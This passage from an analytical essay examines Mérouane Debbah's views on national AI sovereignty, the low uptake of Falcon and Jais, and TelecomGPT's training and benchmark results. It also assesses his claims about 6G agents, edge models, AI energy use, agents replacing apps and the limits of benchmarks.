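| Deployment | The country can run the model on any suitable machines | The country can run the model on any suitable machines |
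| Governance | The country writes the rules | The country writes the rules, within the developer's licence |

A country that trains a model on a foreign cloud has the files once training ends. The cloud company can't take them back, but it can refuse to train the next model. Abu Dhabi therefore controlled Falcon 180B itself but not the programme behind it. Control of the finished model is what counts for a ministry that wants its records to stay private, but the programme matters more to a government trying to keep up with a field in which models age within months.

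Fine-tuning fits Debbah's definition less well. A country that adapts a foreign model gives up control of most of the data and training, two of the four stages in his definition. He doesn't address this conflict. The best way to resolve it is probably to treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and ask what an outsider could take away. Nobody can withdraw a model that a country has already downloaded, but the country may be unable to find out what went into it, which is a serious weakness in a model used for defence or the courts.

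Algeria seems to be heading for the same compromise. Its submission to the United Nations suggests fine-tuning pre-trained models on local data, and Saada's account of the 2026 launch lists "sovereign, open" models for the state and larger national computing centres among the priorities. The hardware will still be foreign. AlgeriaTech describes a school data centre with Nvidia chips and an April 2026 agreement with Huawei for access to its chips. Having two suppliers from rival countries gives Algeria some protection if either cuts it off, but creates complications with both.

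The UAE has already faced those complications, and it does not fully control its AI. After American officials raised concerns about G42's links with China, the company sold its Chinese holdings. Odai Alkawamlh, who directs a data centre near Abu Dhabi airport, told Worldcrunch that his staff removed all the Chinese technology from the building in a few days, including surveillance cameras, code locks and their own phones.

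Debbah's definition also leaves out people. If the foreign engineers who know how to train and repair a model go home, the country keeps the model's files but loses much of its ability to improve it. Export licences can't solve this problem, which may be as serious for the UAE as its dependence on American chips because so many of TII's engineers came from abroad.

### Why few people use Falcon and Jais

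Falcon and Jais, an Arabic and English model from G42's subsidiary Inception and its partners, are far less popular than ChatGPT or Gemini. Debbah told An-Nahar that the reasons are mostly structural: people stick with what they already use, developers have few tools for building on the regional models, and global brands still benefit from an unearned preference. An obvious alternative explanation is that the regional models are worse.

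Debbah's explanation has some merit. ChatGPT is a finished service that anyone can open in a browser, while Falcon 180B was released as a set of files. At two bytes for each of its 180 billion parameters, the model takes up 360 gigabytes, so it needs at least five of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte chips to run. Few developers had that equipment. Falcon also failed to catch on widely in 2023, when it led the rankings of open models, so weakness compared with other open models can't have been the reason.

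Other evidence points towards quality. Worldcrunch reports that Emirati ministries and public companies had orders to build Falcon into their systems but seemed to struggle to get past the experimental stage. Habit and brand preference should matter much less to people who have been told what to use. M42, an Abu Dhabi health company that is sequencing the genomes of the Emirati population, was using Falcon only to improve medical records. One of its executives, Albarah El Khani, said that AI models were still too general for the genetic data. His complaint was about AI models in general, and Worldcrunch cites a survey in which only 4 percent of companies worldwide got added value from AI, so the difficulty was not unique to Falcon. Still, An-Nahar names health care as a field where trust is starting to matter more than raw performance, and at M42 trust was not enough to extend Falcon's use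 to genetic data.

The brand explanation does not fit DeepSeek well. Few people outside China had heard of the company before January 2025, but its model gained users worldwide within weeks because it was good and cheap. Developers then built tools for it. Models often have few tools because few people want to use them, so a lack of tools is hard to treat as a separate cause.

Both explanations are probably true, but at different times. In 2023 Falcon was strong for an open model, but it was hard to run and had no popular service built around it. Better open models later overtook it, so developers had little reason to choose it however good the tools were. Debbah helped build Falcon, so he might naturally prefer the explanation that doesn't fault the model's quality. His remedy is useful under either explanation. He says his colleagues at Khalifa University are turning research models into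 systems that customers can plug in and use, and a hospital would need that work done whether the model came from Abu Dhabi or China.

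## Where Debbah expects foundation models to go

Debbah told Convo AI World that the value of AI lies less in foundation models than in "verticals", the industries that use them, which is why he wants researchers to build plug-in systems. His own vertical is telecommunications. TelecomGPT is a good test of his claim because he and his colleagues published how they made it and how it scored.

### TelecomGPT

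Debbah, Hang Zou and five others thought that training a telecom model from scratch would cost too much, so they started from open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their 2024 paper sets out three stages of further training, each with its own dataset.

In continual pre-training, the model keeps predicting the next token, now on telecom text. The dataset, OpenTelecom, has about 1.7 billion tokens. More than half come from research papers and 11 percent from 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to carry out requests, using example requests paired with good responses. OpenAI's models generated many of the examples in the second dataset, TelecomInstruct, and experts filtered them.

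Alignment tuning uses pairs of responses to the same request, one good and one bad, from a third dataset, TelecomAlign. Training lowers this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives a response, p₀ is the probability before this stage, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one, and β controls how far the model may differ from its starting version. The team defined a good response as an accurate one with no unnecessary information.

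The best version, which started from Meta's Llama 3, skipped the first stage, continual pre-training. The team was short of hardware, and Meta might already have trained Llama 3 on the same public documents. The scores below therefore provide little evidence about the effect of continual pre-training, though it raised the older Llama 2's score on multiple-choice questions by four points.

| Test | Llama 3 8B, general version | TelecomGPT | Best OpenAI score reported |
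|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, % correct | 64.8 | 70.6 | 78 (GPT-4o) |
| Sorting standards documents, % correct | 33.4 | 75.3 | 38.9 (GPT-4o) |
| Restoring missing equations, similarity in % | 40.8 | 49.5 | 49.4 (GPT-4) |
| Filling gaps in code, overlap in % | 9.7 | 39.0 | none |
| Following general instructions, overlap in % | 14.3 | 31.4 | none |

TelecomGPT had an advantage in the sorting test, which produced the most impressive-looking result, because it had been trained on 1,000 examples from each 3GPP working group and GPT-4o had not. The team ran this test before alignment tuning. On about 600 equations, TelecomGPT's average lead over GPT-4 is only 0.07 points, which the paper calls a significant win. Stronger evidence is that TelecomGPT restored 9.5 percent of the equations almost perfectly, compared with 3.8 percent for GPT-4. The last two rows measure how closely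 a model's wording matches the reference answers, so they can't show whether its code runs.

Instruction tuning took about an hour and a half on eight chips, or 12 chip-hours, compared with about 7 million for Falcon 180B. That is very little computing to bring a small model close to GPT-4 in one field, and it is the strongest point in favour of Debbah's claim. But Meta had already paid to train Llama 3, and OpenAI had paid to train the models that wrote much of the teaching material.

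An-Nahar later reported that the team trained TelecomGPT on private data in several languages and designed it to manage networks autonomously. But the 2024 paper describes training on public documents and reports tests only on tasks involving text, equations and code. A later version may fit the newspaper's description better.

### Specialised models and the companies behind them

In 2025, general models still had the best overall scores on the telecom tests run by GSMA, the mobile operators' industry body (Powell, *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI*). Specialised models overtook them in 2026. *TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Debbah co-wrote, reports that a new 27-billion-parameter model averaged 89.6 percent on seven tests, compared with 75.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

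Part of that lead comes from a table-reading test, for which the team gave its own model an easier version. Without that test, TelecomGPT-R1 averages 89.9, still well ahead of Gemini's 80.2 but just behind the 90.0 of an earlier model from the American operator AT&T. The comparison also predates the newest general models. They may not have closed the gap, since Louis Powell, GSMA's director of AI technologies, said in Fierce Network's *GSMA warns telcos against outsourcing AI future to hyperscalers* that general models were improving little on telecom work.

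Debbah is therefore right that specialised training makes a model more useful to an industry, but so far the companies that build the leading models have captured a great deal of the value. Anthropic's first day of trading in November 2026 valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). TelecomGPT-R1, by contrast, is free to download. Investors can be wrong, though, and a company that stopped building new models would soon have little to sell, because the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in September 2026.

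Specialising is also becoming more expensive. Powell reports in *AT&T’s OTel 2.0 is now live* that AT&T's newer model took first place after training on 400 billion telecom tokens, more than 200 times as many as OpenTelecom holds. AT&T's model starts from Google's Gemma 4, and TelecomGPT-R1 from the Chinese model Qwen3.5. If companies like Google stopped releasing such models, the specialists would have to pay for foundation models themselves.

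### Agents on 6G networks

Debbah says engineers built 2G mobile networks for voice, 3G for data, 4G for the internet and 5G for connected devices such as sensors in oil fields. He expects 6G, due around 2030, to serve AI agents. A person's agent would deal directly with a shop's or an airline's, and many agents would do so from moving phones and cars.

Debbah conceded that 5G's benefits for connected devices have not all arrived and that most people use it as faster mobile broadband. The industry could misjudge 6G in the same way, especially since agents already work over existing networks. Debbah answers that agents will carry out millions of transactions and need faster, more reliable connections than people do. That may be true of vehicles, but the TelecomGPT paper points out that a self-driving car can't wait for a language model to finish its answer. A better network wouldn't remove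 that delay.

His idea of sending a description in place of a film applies to pictures too: a model on the first phone describes the picture and a model on the second draws it again. He gave no figures, but a 3-megabyte photo and a 600-byte description show the attraction:

3,000,000 bytes ÷ 600 bytes = 5,000

The method cuts the data sent by a factor of 5,000, but it may not save time. A connection of 100 megabits a second carries the photo in about a quarter of a second. If the second phone needs five seconds to draw a picture from the description, the picture appears later than the photo would have. With that drawing time, the method would be faster only on connections slower than about 5 megabits a second.

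The second picture also can't be the same as the first. The description holds 4,800 bits and the photo file 24 million, so the model has to fill in most of the detail with whatever is likely. The receiver sees a brown dog on a beach, but it isn't the sender's dog. That is fine for an illustration or the background of a video call, but useless for a photo needed as evidence in court. It is dangerous for a medical scan, because the model might draw healthy lungs and leave out the faint shadow the doctor was looking for.

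Debbah recognises that the two phones may have different models and so produce different films from the same description. Even with identical models, the phones would need the same settings and random starting point, and an update to one phone could break the match. He sets a lower target, which engineers call semantic communication, where the two people understand the same thing even if the pictures differ. This is a sensible goal for conversation, but someone has to decide which differences matter.

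The agents also need a common language for their descriptions. English is the default today, but Debbah raised the possibility of designing a new one. The choice affects the result, because if a phone in Algiers sends only the English words "a wedding", the receiving model may well add a church. Debbah raises the same problem with translated answers. A purpose-built language could require the sender to state the place, but every developer would then have to train models to use it.

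### Small models and energy

Debbah expects more AI to run at the edge, on phones and mobile base stations, and this requires smaller models. The memory a model needs for its parameters is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, too much for most phones. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits usually loses some accuracy but cuts this to 3.5 gigabytes, which a good phone can hold alongside its other software. Falcon 180B would still take 90 gigabytes at 4 bits.

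Small models are now good enough for this to matter. The 4-billion-parameter version of TelecomGPT-R1 would need only 2 gigabytes if its parameters were rounded to 4 bits each. Before rounding, it averaged 79.8 on the six telecom tests other than tables, almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that AT&T had released 30 telecom models, some small enough for a technician to use on a phone during an outage.

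Debbah's claim that the edge will make conversation feel immediate is less convincing. Light in a fibre-optic cable takes about 20 milliseconds to reach a data centre 2,000 kilometres away and return, so if an answer takes two or three seconds, most of the delay comes from elsewhere. Debbah expects operators to sell AI as a third subscription beside calls and data, since they control the base stations. Powell told Fierce Network that few operators outside the United States and China employ AI researchers, and that only about 16 percent of the industry's AI deployments were on the network itself.

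Debbah also argues for small models on energy grounds. He said an AI request takes 100 times as much energy as a Google search, but that ratio is far too high for an ordinary text request. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours for a median Gemini prompt, according to RCR Wireless News' *What's the environmental cost of that Gemini prompt?*. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimated 0.31 watt-hours for large models. The usual figure for a search, 0.3 watt-hours, comes from a 2009 Google statement and makes the ratio about one. Oviedo and colleagues think searches use less now, but a search would have to use only about 0.003 watt-hours for Debbah's figure to be right.

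He may have been thinking of older models. United Nations University's *AI’s Environmental Cost, Made Visible* reports that the energy for a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. That implies about 8 watt-hours at the start of that period, or 26 times the old search figure, still well short of 100 times.

The claim is much more accurate for agents, which write far more text and call a model several times. Oviedo and colleagues estimated 3.91 watt-hours for a long request, and Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, puts agentic and reasoning tasks at several to tens of watt-hours. The International Energy Agency says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that such tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text tasks. At 30 watt-hours, a task would use 100 times as much energy as a search and about twice what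 a typical phone battery holds. Small models need less, but the heaviest work will probably stay in data centres, which limits the move to the edge.

### The end of apps

In his July 2024 slides, Debbah linked agents to the "end of apps". On the podcast, he said that a person who wants a car now has to download Uber or its Gulf rival Careem and tap through the menus. In future, he said, the person will ask for one, usually by voice, and an agent will do the rest. An-Nahar reports that he saw 2026 as a possible tipping point if agents could work across services, remember things for longer and operate under proper governance.

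He was right that 2026 would be an important year. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). The agents can send emails and buy things through accounts the user connects. In October, Meta said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

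Ten million is under 3 percent of the population of those two countries, and people who set up an agent can still use apps. These agents also depend on the services behind the apps. To book a car, for example, an agent needs Careem's drivers, prices and payment system, and Careem has good reason to keep customers in its own app, where it can show them offers. Voice is also awkward on a crowded train or for choosing between ten pairs of shoes. Agents may well replace a lot of tapping through menus, but nothing launched in 2026 shows that phones will soon do without apps.

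### Benchmarks and leaderboards

Debbah's complaint that exam-style benchmarks are far from everyday use is one of his best arguments, but everyday use is hard to grade because tasks like writing a professional email have no answer key. He described paying people to grade the answers, which is expensive, or having a stronger model do it. But there is no stronger model to grade the strongest one, and a model acting as judge may give higher scores to writing that resembles its own.

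In his 2024 slides, by contrast, Debbah called Falcon 180B the world's most powerful open model, cited its place on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and presented its successor, Falcon 2, as top-ranked too. If exam-style rankings are a poor measure of everyday use, these rankings were weak evidence of Falcon's usefulness.

The telecom benchmark, which GSMA launched in early 2025 and Debbah's 6G centre helped develop, was meant to be more practical, but its first version also included a set of general maths problems. GSMA reported at the launch that GPT-4 scored under 75 percent on telecom questions and under 40 percent on sorting standards documents. The second version added tests on finding the cause of network faults and turning an engineer's request into network settings. No model reached 30 on the settings test.

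That test is not among the seven on which TelecomGPT-R1 scored 89.6. Four of the seven are multiple choice, so the score has much the same weakness that Debbah described. His team also had advantages. He co-wrote one of the tests, and his university's institute leads the programme's group on network management and configuration, according to Middle East AI News' *Open Telco AI Leaderboard Release 3 launched at MWC Barcelona*. Wang and colleagues removed training questions that exactly matched test questions, but reworded copies could have remained.

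In *TeleCom-Bench*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese equipment maker ZTE tested eight leading models on tasks from live networks, which are closer to daily work than multiple-choice questions. The models scored above 90 percent at recognising what an engineer wanted but only about 30 percent at producing a solution. Debbah told An-Nahar that he wants networks to repair themselves without human intervention, and these results suggest that general models are far from being able to do that. TelecomGPT-R1 was not among the eight, and this benchmark would be a much better test of it than more multiple-choice questions.

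### Safety

Debbah's public remarks on safety are brief and mostly concern everyday faults. In the 2023 slides, he warned that models can repeat social prejudices and offensive language from their training data, that they may handle private information, and that their answers are hard to explain. He recommended diverse data, careful testing, techniques to reduce bias, and monitoring after release. To help explain answers, he suggested LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of an input affected a prediction. These methods are better suited to a model that approves or rejects loans than to one that writes long reports.

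By 2025 the emphasis had moved towards control by institutions. The An-Nahar interview covers transparency, auditability, compliance with local law and the governance of agents, though it isn't always clear that the words are Debbah's. It doesn't specify who should be able to stop an agent or who pays when one makes a bad purchase. TelecomGPT's alignment tuning doesn't answer these questions either, since it trained the model to be concise and accurate, not to refuse harmful requests.

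Debbah doesn't discuss loss of human control over AI or catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, in his surviving interviews and slides. Nobody asked him about these risks, so his views are unknown, but both bear on what he recommends. He wants agents to spend people's money and networks to run without human intervention, which makes it important that someone can stop them. He also favours open models, which a developer can't take back from someone who uses them to cause harm.

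### New architectures

Debbah suggested to An-Nahar that future breakthroughs may come from new architectures inspired by biology and advanced mathematics rather than from larger models. An architecture is the way a network's parts connect and pass information. He said researchers still don't understand how intelligence emerges from structure or how several models can work together well, and he saw an opportunity for the Arab world in this research. Debbah specializes in random matrices, which may incline him to favor mathematical approaches.

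This departs from the Falcon paper's argument for adding computing power. The two views are compatible if larger models bring steady progress and new architectures bring occasional jumps. But Debbah named no architecture and gave no date, so his prediction is hard to check.

His own team's results show a third source of progress, specialised training. Before that training, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had an average telecom score of 52.9, and the 27-billion-parameter version scored 64.2. Specialised training then raised the larger model's score to 89.6 with no change of architecture. That gain of 25.4 points was more than twice the gain from size.
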